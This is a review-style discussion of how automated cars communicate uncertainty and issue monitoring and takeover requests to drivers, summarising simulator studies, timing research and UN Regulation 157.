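Of these inputs, only the bend calculation directly indicates whether the car will fail. A poor distance reading hardly matters on an empty road, and a car with perfect sensors may still fail if another driver changes lanes without warning, which Faltaous and colleagues list as a separate source of uncertainty. To turn the inputs into an accurate percentage, developers would have to compare them with what happened next. When the display reads 80 per cent, the car should cope about 80 times out of 100. Checking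 this takes a lot of driving, because a good car seldom fails.

Most experimenters avoid the problem by deciding in advance when the simulated car will perform poorly and programming the display to match. Faltaous and colleagues generated their reliability values by averaging seven sine waves, so the display rose and fell smoothly but for long stretches had no connection with how well the car was performing.

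Scripting the uncertainty signal makes sense in a test of a display, because every participant sees the same thing, but it doesn't test how well a car can estimate its own uncertainty. A real estimate would sometimes rise when nothing was wrong and sometimes stay low before a failure, so experiments with a well-timed script probably show close to the best that a display could achieve.

### Turning the estimate into a level

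The simplest displays have only one message. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers an icon of a confused face with open palms whenever the situation was unclear. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars that filled as the system's confidence rose, which Krüger and colleagues compare to the signal bars on a mobile phone. Faltaous and colleagues placed a strip of 30 lights above a tablet, whose colour ranged from red for low reliability to green for high.

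Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency* (2019), gave their simulated car a heartbeat. They chose it because a person's heart beats faster under stress, so drivers should understand it without much training. The rate depended on how far the driver could see through fog. If v is the visibility in metres, between 91 and 1,006, the displayed rate was

beats per minute = 50 + 90 × (1,006 − v) / (1,006 − 91)

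The drive used four evenly spaced levels of visibility, from a clear road to the thickest fog, for which the formula gave rates of 50, 80, 110 and 140 beats per minute. The formula treats each lost metre of visibility as equally serious, a choice that was not based on any real system's failures.

Research in other fields offers some guidance on how many levels of uncertainty to show. Kunze's thesis describes experiments by Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch (2005) in which people bought shares using an aid that displayed its uncertainty in 5, 7 or 13 levels. People did better with more levels, and it made little difference whether the aid used numbers, words or blurred icons. They could look at the display while they decided, but a driver busy with something else can only glance at it, so the extra levels may help less in a car.

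Displays also differ in whether they describe the system's state or tell the driver what to do. Kunze cites a 2017 study by Noah and others in which people found it easier to match a display to the intended level of reliability when it described the system's state than when it gave an instruction. He concludes that a car should show its state, such as moderate uncertainty, and let the driver decide how to respond.

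### Looking away longer and taking over faster

Helldin and colleagues tested 59 drivers in a simulator with snowy conditions and showed the seven bars to some of them. According to Kunze, drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things than drivers without them, yet took over faster when they had to. This suggests that the bars did more than make drivers nervous, since nervous drivers would have watched the road more in all conditions.

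A good display should have this effect. A driver who can rely on the car to signal when it may fail does not need to keep checking for herself, and she starts to prepare when the bars drop. However, Krüger and colleagues class the simulated system as Level 2. In a real Level 2 car, the extra time spent looking away would be misuse, and it would be dangerous whenever the car failed without lowering the bars.

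Beller, Heesen and Vollrath measured safety by time to collision, the seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. The confused-face icon increased this margin. Drivers who saw the icon also turned their attention to the road before critical situations and had better situation awareness. The icon appeared only when something was unclear, so drivers did not have to interpret a scale.

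Neither experiment shows whether people would still use such a display after the novelty had worn off. Large, Burnett and others (2019), whose work Kunze also describes, had people make a 30-minute simulated commute in a Level 3 car on five consecutive days. Participants could do what they liked while the car drove itself. One group had a screen in the centre console that showed the status of each sensor in green, amber or red. On the fourth day, when the screen was no longer new to this group, everyone had to make an emergency takeover, and those with the screen were quicker to look at the road and put at least one hand on the wheel.

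### The heartbeat experiment

Kunze and colleagues measured more of the steps between display and takeover than earlier researchers had. Their 34 participants each spent 20 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car travelling at 70 mph on a motorway, while they searched for targets among distracting shapes on a tablet. One group saw the heartbeat and its number in the instrument cluster, which turned red for half a second whenever the rate went up. The other saw no uncertainty display. The researchers had told everyone that the system could fail and might ask them to take over.

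Now and then the experimenter asked participants how much they trusted the car at that moment, as a percentage. Participants who had the heartbeat trusted the car less as the fog thickened and more as it cleared. The other participants' trust did not vary with the fog, although they could see it through the windscreen whenever they looked up. Perhaps they were too busy with the tablet to notice it, or did not think of fog as a problem for the car's sensors.

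People's behaviour followed the same pattern. The group with the heartbeat completed fewer searches as visibility fell, while the other group kept searching at about the same rate. Across both groups, each additional ten points of trust went with about 0.6 more searches a minute, and people who reported less trust checked the road and instruments more often.

Gaze changed most clearly just before the takeover. For 40 seconds the road was clear and the heartbeat was at its slowest. Then thick fog came down and the heartbeat stayed at its maximum for another 40 seconds, until the car issued a takeover request. In the fog, participants with the heartbeat spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than they had before it, and that much less looking at the tablet. Participants without the heartbeat did not significantly change where they looked. Those with it also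 answered more questions correctly when the researchers froze the simulation and asked what was happening around the car.

The takeover request came seven seconds before drivers would have reached a stationary vehicle, while another vehicle was passing on the right.

| | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision | 2.77 seconds | 1.64 seconds |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
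| Takeover time | 2.09 seconds | 2.36 seconds |

Drivers with the heartbeat kept a larger margin and swerved less sharply. Their takeover times were slightly shorter, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The heartbeat therefore helped mostly after drivers had begun to act, and they could plan a smoother manoeuvre if they already knew about the traffic beside them. At 70 mph, a car travels about 220 metres in seven seconds, more than twice the distance anyone could see in the fog. Drivers could not have seen the obstacle when the request came, so knowing about the surrounding traffic was particularly valuable.

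The study's design favoured the display. All participants met the same conditions in the same order, and the only failure came at the end of the drive, in the thickest fog, after the heartbeat had been at its maximum for 40 seconds. The heartbeat worked like an early warning then, and a single chime at the start of the fog might have helped just as much. The evidence for several levels comes from the rest of the drive, where trust and work on the tablet changed gradually with visibility.

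In normal use, a driver would pass through many fog banks without incident. This experiment doesn't show how long she would keep looking up each time the heartbeat signal quickened.

### What it costs to watch the display

Before the takeover request, participants spent about 12 per cent of the time looking at the heartbeat display, and those glances told them nothing about the road. They reported more effort than the other group, and in interviews they complained particularly about having to check the display constantly. They did not report more frustration, and their own heart rates were no higher, so the display seems to have been tiring to use without making them anxious.

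They also completed fewer searches than the other group at every level of visibility, including on a clear road. At Level 3, being able to do something else is one of the main reasons to buy the car. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would put in this much effort for long, particularly if the car kept working well. They cite a study by Large and others in which people who had to monitor a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed some of its changes.

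The obvious remedy is a display people can notice without looking straight at it. In his thesis, Kunze developed one that combined a strip of light at the edge of the driver's view with vibration in the seat, and compared it in a simulator with the heartbeat display. Drivers glanced at the new display less often and found it took less effort, and the benefits for trust and driving remained. Krüger and colleagues add that the seat vibrated only at the highest level of uncertainty, so a driver looking at a screen could ignore small changes and still notice the most serious one.

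Another way to keep the driver's eyes near the road is to move the secondary task to a head-up display. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) describes three designs for a Level 3 car that also show the car's uncertainty on that display, to guide the driver's gaze back to the road.

A display could also cut wasted effort by showing recent history. Kunze describes research by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots who used an automated aid to deal with in-flight icing. A line graph of the aid's confidence over time helped them perform better and calibrate their trust without demanding too much attention. Drivers have to check a heartbeat display more often than a graph, because it shows only the present and they can't catch up on what they missed while looking away.

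#### Separate signals for separate functions

A single overall level doesn't show the driver which part of the system is in trouble. In one experiment that Kunze reviews, people worked with eight automated aids, seven of them perfectly reliable. When the eighth failed, they became less willing to use the others, although knowing each aid's reliability helped them judge the aids separately. A driver might likewise lose trust in a car's distance-keeping because its steering was uncertain. Lee and See described this as a lack of specificity.

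Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, used a simulator to test separate uncertainty signals for different driving functions. The signals improved takeovers most for less experienced drivers. In interviews, participants said the extra workload limited the benefit. The added detail gave drivers a better basis for their decisions but also more to read, and experienced drivers may already have known much of it from looking at the road.

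The same researchers then tested 11 ways of showing different levels of uncertainty in an augmented-reality display, which draws graphics over the driver's view of the road. Changes of colour and animation worked particularly well. This second study tested only whether people could read the signals, not whether the new design would solve the workload problem.

#### Sight, sound and vibration

*Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023) compares visual signals, sounds and vibrations with a drive without any of them. The 34 participants did a secondary task in a virtual-reality simulator. Sound and vibration improved their trust, sense of safety and experience of the drive. They also did less of the secondary task in critical situations when the car communicated its confidence. The findings are consistent with Kunze's argument that the signal should use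 a sense that is not already occupied, though better ratings do not show that people would take over better.

Krüger and colleagues used vibration to convey what a car was unsure about. Fourteen drivers wore a belt with small motors around the waist. A vibration at the front or back, left or right, told them where another vehicle was approaching from, and it grew stronger as the time to collision fell below nine seconds:

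intensity = (9 − time to collision) / 9

At three seconds the belt would vibrate at about two-thirds of its full range. If the simulated sensors could not determine which of two lanes the other vehicle was in, the vibration moved back and forth between the two directions once a second. Drivers understood the signal and used it when they needed it, for example when fog limited their view. The belt aided people who were driving, so the experiment did not test a handover. But it suggests that people can use uncertain information as long as the signal also makes clear what is uncertain.

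### Traffic, distraction and a warning before the request

Simulator studies usually keep the traffic and the secondary task the same for everyone. On a real journey a driver may be watching a film on an empty motorway or answering messages in heavy traffic, and a display that works in one case might not work in the other. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, varied both. (This is Lars Kunze, a professor of robotics in Bristol, not the Alexander Kunze who developed the heartbeat.)

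Sixty people took part in an online simulation of a Level 3 car. They received takeover requests that left them little time to respond, in scenarios with different traffic conditions and secondary tasks. The car communicated its uncertainty through a preparatory alert before the takeover request in some scenarios but not in others.

With the preparatory alert, participants gave higher ratings for the amount of notice, how prepared they felt and how effective the alerts were. They also better understood the reason for the takeover request and were more likely to think it came at an appropriate time. The alert reduced how much trust, fatigue and stress affected their responses. This may be the most useful finding, since manufacturers cannot control how tired or trusting drivers are.

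The alert helped much less with distraction, making it only modestly easier to switch from a demanding task to driving. People still found the switch hard. Someone who knows that a request to take over is likely still has to put down a half-finished message, look up and work out what the traffic is doing.

The alert's benefit seems to hold in heavier traffic and with different secondary tasks, but it shrinks when the driver is very distracted. That conclusion applies mainly to how people judged the alert. Participants in an online study don't have to find the pedals or steer a moving car past an obstacle, and this matters because the display in Kunze's heartbeat experiment improved the manoeuvre more than the speed of the first response. The preparatory alert was also closer to a monitoring request than to a continuous display, so it provides little evidence about whether drivers benefit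 from seeing the car's confidence at other times.

### Showing the limits of a Level 2 car

At Level 2 the driver should already be watching the road, so an uncertainty display should instead help her recognise when part of the automation is about to stop working, and which part.

Monsaingeon and colleagues tested this with 40 drivers aged 39 to 65, who came to a simulator once a week for three weeks. All had a positive attitude to automation. Before driving, they worked through a tutorial explaining how the system might fail in sharp bends, traffic jams and fog, and on roads with worn markings. Each of the two main test drives contained 20 such situations, one every 90 seconds. The automation handled 16 of them and partly or fully disengaged in the other four.

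Half of the drivers had a basic interface that showed only which functions were active. The others also saw a cloud in the instrument cluster. It was yellow when the car was approaching a limit of the automation, and large and red when the car was about to reach it. A short message gave the reason and the action to take, such as slowing to 85 km/h for a sharp bend. The steering wheel also became stiffer while the automation was steering. When the automation stopped, the wheel jerked and a sequence of tones played.

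The fuller interface improved driving only in fog. After the automation dropped out in fog, drivers with the cloud strayed an average of about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. In bends and on roads with worn-away markings, there was no significant difference between the groups, although both improved with experience. In traffic jams, the interface did not help drivers keep a longer gap.

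Drivers with the cloud learned more about some of the system's limits. They scored 6.2 out of 10 for accuracy when asked whether the car could steer through any bend, against 4.3 for the others, but they did not drive better in bends. When asked whether the car could brake for a vehicle ahead whatever its speed, they scored 3.8 and the others 2.0, so both groups were mostly wrong about a limit that the tutorial had described.

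Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers used the parts of the display differently. In bends they had about 20 seconds to read the message, which improved their knowledge but drew their eyes to the instrument cluster. In fog the information appeared for only three seconds. Drivers with the cloud did not look at the cluster more than the others, but they may have noticed the cloud's colour and size in their peripheral vision and prepared to steer. This explanation fits Kunze's results with peripheral displays, but it is still a guess, because the group with the cloud also had the sounds and the vibration, and either could have produced the improvement.

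Drivers rated their workload higher with the fuller interface, at 21.6 out of 60 compared with 16.2 for the basic version. Both figures are low, and some extra work may help a bored driver stay alert. Workload fell between the first and last drives in both groups, but it fell no faster with the fuller interface, so three weeks of practice did not remove the difference.

Between the two test drives, trust rose by a median of one point on a ten-point scale among drivers with the fuller interface, while the median change in the other group was zero. Monsaingeon and colleagues regard this as a benefit, but the drivers had become only slightly better at handling failures. At Level 2, a display that raises trust without improving takeovers could make driving less safe.

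### More trust when it is justified, or only more caution?

There is fairly good evidence that a display can lower trust when the car is likely to fail. In the heartbeat experiment, drivers reported less trust when the fog came down, their gaze and work on the tablet also changed appropriately, and the takeover that followed was safer.

It is much less certain that a display can raise trust, or at least let the driver relax, when the car is likely to cope. When the heartbeat was at its slowest, participants did not trust the car significantly more than people with no display, and they did less on the tablet. They had learned to tell good conditions from bad, which Lee and See call resolution, but compared with the group without a display they had only become more cautious. Helldin's experiment is the main evidence that a display can both let drivers relax and help them take over, because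 drivers with the seven bars looked away for longer and still took over faster.

Part of the difference may come from the design of the heartbeat. A red flash marked each increase in uncertainty, but nothing marked a decrease, so a driver had to keep looking to learn when she could relax. Vibration has a similar weakness. In an earlier study of seat vibrations by Kunze, described by Krüger and colleagues, people found signals for rising uncertainty more intuitive than signals for falling uncertainty. A light at the edge of view could show both without much effort from the driver, so Kunze's peripheral display is the most promising candidate. However, its reported advantage was over the heartbeat, and it would still have to let people do more on a clear road than they do with no display.

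Several researchers found that displays increased trust, but this is not enough to judge a display by, because a misleading one might increase trust too. Kunze describes experiments by Dzindolet and others (2003), in which people searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. Explaining why the aid made mistakes increased trust and reliance regardless of how reliable the aid was. In the experiment by Faltaous and colleagues, the car failed in 30 per cent of encounters whether the lights stayed in the red or the green part of their range. Eighteen of the 20 participants noticed no difference in the car's performance, but said they trusted it more when the lights were reddish. They may have been judging how accurate the display was, as Khastgir's participants perhaps did when they had a poor car and a truthful description of it.

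All 20 of those participants wanted cars to communicate their reliability, and 70 per cent wanted it in risky situations. A display that stayed quiet the rest of the time would take up less attention, but drivers would come to read its silence as permission to look away, which is safe only if the car recognises nearly all of its likely failures. To find out whether a display improves calibration in both directions, researchers would have to test it with a real estimate of the car's uncertainty, including the estimate's mistakes, over weeks of mostly uneventful journeys. Even the longer studies lasted only days. Large and colleagues ran theirs for five days. Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch videos of real drives over three days, with graphics showing what the car detected and predicted, and measured only their perceptions.

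## Early notices and takeover requests: timing, channel and content

A car can issue a monitoring request when it approaches a place its automation may not be able to handle. This is an early notice to watch the road but not yet take control. The driver doesn't have to keep checking for it, as she would with a continuous display. If the automation reaches its limit, the car issues a takeover request. Otherwise it cancels the notice, and the driver can go back to her phone.

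Monitoring requests and takeover requests can draw on different information. A takeover request often depends on sensors, which may not detect a pedestrian standing behind a lorry. A monitoring request can rely on a map that shows every zebra crossing, so it can come before there is anything to see. It also differs from a stepped takeover request, which always ends with the driver driving. *When there is no rush to take over* examines a stepped request for freeway exits, where the need to end automated driving is known well in advance.

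### Two warnings at a zebra crossing

*Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared the two-stage warning with a takeover request alone. It analysed the driving of 38 people, who played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove through a town at 50 km/h. Each drive passed five zebra crossings. At two of them, pedestrians stepped out from behind a bus stop or a lorry, and the participant had to intervene.

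In the two-stage drive, a gong sounded 12 seconds before every crossing, a voice said "Please monitor" and a yellow eye appeared on the dashboard. The automation kept working. If pedestrians appeared, a sharp double beep and a spoken request to take over followed seven seconds later, and the automation switched off, leaving a time budget of five seconds. In the other drive, the same participants had the same time budget but no early notice.

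The notice prepared people for the takeover request. When the request came, they were already looking at the road in 61 of 68 cases, compared with 15 of 67 without the notice. On average, they had a hand on the wheel 0.4 seconds before the request, although nobody had told them to, compared with 2.6 seconds after it without the notice. They also braked sooner, after 1.86 seconds rather than 2.30, and their smallest time to collision was 2.83 seconds rather than 2.56. Lu and colleagues calculate that, at a deceleration of 8 m/s², braking 0.44 seconds earlier takes another 13 km/h off the car's speed.

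In the seven cases where participants were not looking, they had glanced up after the notice and then returned to their game. Seven seconds was long enough for some people's attention to drift again, so an even earlier notice would not necessarily prepare drivers better.

The notices had few drawbacks for the participants. They braked unnecessarily only once in 114 approaches to an empty crossing, and between crossings they spent about as much time looking at the road as without the notices. With the notices, they rated their workload lower and their confidence in the system higher (84 out of 100, compared with 75), and 31 of the 38 preferred the two-stage system.

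### When the second warning does not come

Everyone then made a third drive, in which the car gave a monitoring request at each of three crossings. The first two crossings were empty. At the third, pedestrians stepped out but the car gave no takeover request, as might happen if its sensors missed them.

Three of the 38 participants drove into the pedestrians. They had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but did nothing. In interviews afterwards, all three said they had been relying on the takeover request. The others braked in time, but later and harder than before.

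| | Both warnings | Takeover request only | Monitoring request only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from the pedestrians' appearance to braking | 1.86 seconds | 2.30 seconds | 2.37 seconds |
| Average smallest time to collision | 2.83 seconds | 2.56 seconds | 1.98 seconds |

The last column leaves out the three people who never braked. Even without them, people who were watching the road but heard no request braked about as late as people who had to look up from a game when the request came, so the lack of a second warning cancelled out the advantage of the first.

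Practice cannot explain the delay, because it should have made participants brake sooner. In the two-stage drive, they had braked 2.06 seconds after their first request and 1.82 seconds after their second. The shorter time to collision is harder to interpret because a takeover request also switched off the automation, which slowed the car slightly. Part of the larger margin in the earlier drives may have come from that slowing. Lu and colleagues also had no drive in which the car failed without any warning. A monitoring request alone may well be better than no warning, since it at least gets the driver to look up.

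Lu and colleagues had told participants that a takeover request would come only if the car detected the event. But every time participants had needed to act, including during training, they had received a request. They may have learned to respond to the beep and not to the pedestrians. Or they may have taken the silence to mean that the car was dealing with the situation, which is reasonable at Level 3, where the car must issue a request when it cannot cope. A monitoring request in effect turns a Level 3 driver into a Level 2 driver, who has to find hazards herself, but because a takeover request usually follows, she learns that she doesn't have to.

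A more reliable car could make this problem worse. If it issues a request for 99 hazards out of 100, its driver gets almost no experience of hazards that come without one.

Lu and colleagues suggest studying whether it helps to vary how often a takeover request follows a monitoring request. That may not address the cause, because three of the five notices in the two-stage drive had already led to nothing. Participants had learned that a notice could come without a hazard, but they had never met a hazard without a request, so practising that situation seems more promising. Asking people to hold the wheel may help a little, although the three who hit the pedestrians were already holding it. In an earlier experiment by Gold, Lorenz and others (2013), described by Lu and colleagues, fewer people failed to intervene when they monitored with their hands on the wheel than when they only watched.

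### How long people take to respond

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on how long drivers need to take over and how much time cars give them. They measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its range. They do not count putting a hand on the wheel, because it is closer to a reflex and takes about the same time in most situations.

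A 2019 analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and others found average takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Reports from four vehicle manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, give a much lower mean of 1.14 seconds. Manufacturers' test drivers may be watching for trouble, while most simulator participants have something else to do, so the lower mean does not show that owners will respond faster on real roads than people do in simulators.

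Most people respond within a few seconds, but a few take much longer, which an average doesn't show. In a 2015 experiment by Melcher and others, the median response time was 3.5 seconds and the slowest was 6.7 seconds. Researchers commonly use a time budget of seven seconds, which would have left the slowest driver 0.3 seconds to avoid the hazard.

Heavy traffic can lengthen takeover times. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and others, younger drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Older drivers were no slower than younger ones in that experiment. But in a 2018 experiment by Li and others, in which people had been reading, older drivers took 4.3 seconds and younger ones 3.6.

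Du, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time*, found that drivers were less ready to take over, and did so less well, when they had a mentally demanding task, little notice or heavy oncoming traffic. But when their task was easy, heavy oncoming traffic made them pay more attention to the road and respond faster.

### Why more time makes the first response slower

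Drivers who have more time to respond usually take longer to begin. The table uses figures that Liang and colleagues collected from experiments by Gold and others (2013), Shahini and others (2023) and Wu and others (2024). The last column is the time budget minus the average takeover time.

| Experiment | Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5 seconds | 2.10 seconds | 2.90 seconds |
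| Gold | 7 seconds | 2.89 seconds | 4.11 seconds |
| Shahini | 5 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 2.95 seconds |
| Shahini | 8 seconds | 2.45 seconds | 5.55 seconds |
| Shahini | 10 seconds | 2.60 seconds | 7.40 seconds |
| Wu | 3 seconds | 2.07 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Wu | 7 seconds | 2.98 seconds | 4.02 seconds |
| Wu | 11 seconds | 3.47 seconds | 7.53 seconds |
| Wu | 15 seconds | 3.08 seconds | 11.92 seconds |

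A driver with three seconds has to brake or swerve almost at once, and she may overreact. With 11 seconds, she can look for the hazard, check her mirrors and choose between braking and changing lanes. She first responds later because she spends some of the extra time finding out what is happening, but she still has more time left for the manoeuvre. In Wu's experiment, raising the time budget from three seconds to 11 delayed the first response by 1.4 seconds and left 6.6 more seconds after it.

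A slow takeover time is therefore not necessarily a bad sign, and comparing warnings by response speed alone may favour the one that rushes people. People also don't always respond more slowly when given more time. In Wu's experiment, they responded slightly faster with 15 seconds than with 11. In a 2022 experiment by Huang and Pitts, raising the budget from four seconds to seven made almost no difference.

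Liang and colleagues want cars to adapt the time budget to the driver and the road, using the formula

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is time that the designer adds to allow for errors in the prediction and to keep the driver from feeling rushed. Across the experiments compared, the budgets that researchers recommended implied an average buffer of six seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The six-second average depends heavily on which budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so a longer one might have worked better.

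At some point, extra time must stop helping. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may treat the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues hypothesize an upside-down U, with takeovers first improving with more time and then slowly getting worse, but nobody has yet measured this curve. The evidence on where the peak lies is inconsistent. Wan and Wu (2018) tested time budgets from three to 60 seconds and found ten seconds acceptable, while the older people in a 2020 experiment by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15. The best budget probably depends on whether the driver has to avoid an obstacle or only take over before an exit.

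### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which work at Level 3. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand". For an event that the car can plan for, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, the demand must come as soon as the car detects it.

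The system must keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over. Within four seconds of the demand, it must make the warning more intense and, if the car is moving, add a signal that the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². This manoeuvre may not begin until ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or its automated system has a severe failure.

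The ten seconds are the shortest time the car must normally wait before it stops relying on the driver. They do not guarantee the driver that much time before a hazard. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself. In Lu's experiment, by contrast, the automation switched off when the takeover request began and left the driver to prevent the crash.

For planned events, the rule implies a long warning distance. The first version of the regulation, in force since 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, a car that holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs

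36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 361 + 163 = 524 metres

to stop. It would have to know about the end of its operating area more than half a kilometre ahead, which is easier with a map than with a camera.

Stopping the car protects a driver who has fallen asleep or become ill, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to traffic behind it. The rule gives the driver a second chance, but a good takeover request is still needed to make such stops rare.

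A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 171, has covered Level 2 driver assistance since 2024 and requires the system to warn a driver who becomes disengaged. UN working groups have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems that do more than keep to a motorway lane.

### Sound, light and vibration

A driver looking at a phone may miss a light or icon. She can hear an alert wherever she is looking, but music may mask it or she may have switched alerts off. She can feel the seat vibrate without looking or listening, but only if she is touching it in the right places.

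Yoon and others (2019) tested every combination of these channels with drivers who were talking on the phone or watching a video. Liang and colleagues report the average takeover times.

| Channel | During a phone conversation | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 seconds | 2.42 seconds |
| Vibration | 2.49 seconds | 2.18 seconds |
| Sound | 2.32 seconds | 2.23 seconds |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 seconds | 1.88 seconds |
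| Sound and vibration | 2.18 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 seconds | 1.97 seconds |
| All three | 2.22 seconds | 1.95 seconds |

Drivers were slowest with the visual signal alone. Every pair of channels was faster than any single channel, but adding a third brought no further gain. The differences between pairs are small compared with those between drivers, whose times had a standard deviation of about a second, so the table supports using two channels more strongly than it supports any particular pair.

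A pair of signals without sound could be especially useful to drivers who cannot hear well. Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, tested visual signals, seat vibration and both together with 40 people in a driving simulator. The car was travelling at 60 mph when roadworks blocked its lane, and participants had to brake and then steer into an adjacent lane. With both signals, they first touched the brake or turned the wheel after an average of 1.38 seconds, compared with 1.61 for the visual signal alone and 1.65 for vibration alone. They also began to steer around the roadworks about 0.4 seconds sooner.

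The experiment shows that a request can work well without sound, but not how drivers with hearing loss would use one, because no participant reported hearing loss. Half of the participants wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise, which made no significant difference to how they responded. This is expected because none of the requests used sound, and groups of 20 were too small to rule out a modest effect. People who have been deaf for years may also scan the road differently from someone who has just put in earplugs.

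Some participants had trouble feeling the seat's vibration, while others found it strong. A manufacturer that relied on vibration would need to put the motors somewhere else or let drivers adjust the vibration.

*Buzz Buzz*, Pandey's (2021) doctoral thesis on vibration cues, describes research by Politis and others in which warnings felt more urgent and more annoying as they used more channels, although the effect on annoyance was smaller. Because takeover requests tend to use several channels, Pandey concludes that an early cue should use only one, so that drivers do not mistake it for a request to take over.

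Pandey tested this idea with people who played Fruit Ninja while a video showed a Level 4 car driving. Some felt vibration patterns representing particular road and traffic situations. They answered more questions about the situation correctly than people without the cues, and looked up less often. The cues did not seem to make them worse at the game. The cues conveyed information impressively well, but they could be risky before a handover, because people who look up less depend more on the cue being right, as Lu's participants depended on the beep. Nobody in Pandey's experiment had to take control.

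### What the message should contain

A takeover request can convey that something is wrong, what it is and what the driver should do. Each addition makes the message more useful but slower to understand.

Chu and colleagues compared three kinds of message. A plain alert showed a red circle or vibrated the middle of the seat. An informative message showed where another vehicle was approaching from behind, and an instruction pointed to the safer lane. People first responded to the plain alert after 1.45 seconds on average, to the informative message after 1.58 and to the instruction after 1.61.

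The informative message produced the smoothest manoeuvres, although it did not get the fastest responses. When the visual signal and vibration were combined, peak acceleration, which is higher in abrupt manoeuvres, averaged 9.1 m/s² with the plain alert, 8.1 with the instruction and 7.6 with the informative message. People who knew where the other vehicle was may have planned their move before making it. Similarly, drivers with a longer time budget can start later but drive better.

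The channel has to suit the content. People took 2.94 seconds to begin steering when an instruction came only through vibration, longer than when the same instruction was shown as an arrow. A vibration is easy to notice, but a new pattern of vibrations is hard to translate into "move left". Earlier experiments had not settled whether information or instructions work better. Chu and colleagues cite one with 24 people in which instructions led to marginally faster responses, and another with 21 in which information did.

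The plain alert had an advantage in Chu's experiment that it would lack on the road. The obstacle was always a set of roadworks, and participants had practised braking and steering around it. They already knew what was wrong and most of what to do, so they needed the red circle only to know when to act. An owner who hears a chime for the first time in months also has to work out what is wrong and how to respond.

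It makes sense to put the plain alert first and add one short piece of information if there is time. With little time, the addition should be an icon or a location that the driver can take in while looking up. With ten seconds or more, the car can also name the cause. Speech can describe an unfamiliar problem without making the driver look at a screen, but the driver has to wait for the sentence to finish. A three-second sentence would take more than half of a five-second time budget. Lu's system played a sound before the speech in both of its warnings, but neither Lu nor Chu compared speech with a tone.

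Wording also affects what drivers think they are responsible for. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), a conceptual paper on cars that hold conversations, argues that "please look ahead" and "you can continue reading" imply different duties for the driver and different behaviour from the car. By this reasoning, "Please monitor" leaves out what Lu's participants most needed to know, which is that they should not wait for another signal before acting. "Watch for pedestrians and brake if you see one" would make this clear. It remains to be tested whether people would act on it after dozens of reliable takeover requests.

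### When a notice becomes a nuisance

Lu's participants heard five monitoring requests in about 14 minutes and were happy with them. A commuter whose car gave one before every zebra crossing might hear hundreds a month, nearly all requiring no action. Drivers who repeatedly receive needless warnings may stop responding, and even a correct notice can be unwelcome.

*When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested the timing of spoken messages with 41 people who rode as passengers in a simulated Level 4 car. They watched the road, did a counting task with regular breaks on a phone, or watched videos on the phone. In one set of rides, the car played a message at each of six events. In the other, it played the message immediately for one event, delayed it by 20 seconds for two and played none for the remaining three. The researchers had chosen the timing for each event beforehand.

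Participants found selective speech much less disruptive, with the average interruption rating falling from 3.71 to 2.14 out of seven, and slightly more appropriate overall. But they rated it less useful (3.71, compared with 4.51), and their trust in the car's decisions about when to speak did not change. The loss of usefulness came from the events that the car did not announce. Delaying a message about a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival made it less disruptive without significantly reducing its usefulness.

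Silence was most controversial when the car yielded to a pedestrian. The passengers were watching the road and could see her, so a message told them little about the traffic, but it did tell them that the car had noticed her. Without the message, the usefulness rating fell from 4.71 to 2.39, and one passenger said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Lu's three participants, who saw pedestrians, heard nothing and waited, did not suspect that the car might have missed the pedestrians.

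People who trusted automated cars more before the experiment tended to prefer the selective system, while those who trusted them less wanted more confirmation. Letting owners choose how many messages they get would please more people, but the drivers most likely to overtrust the car could end up with the fewest. A manufacturer could let owners adjust comments about the journey and keep monitoring and takeover requests fixed.

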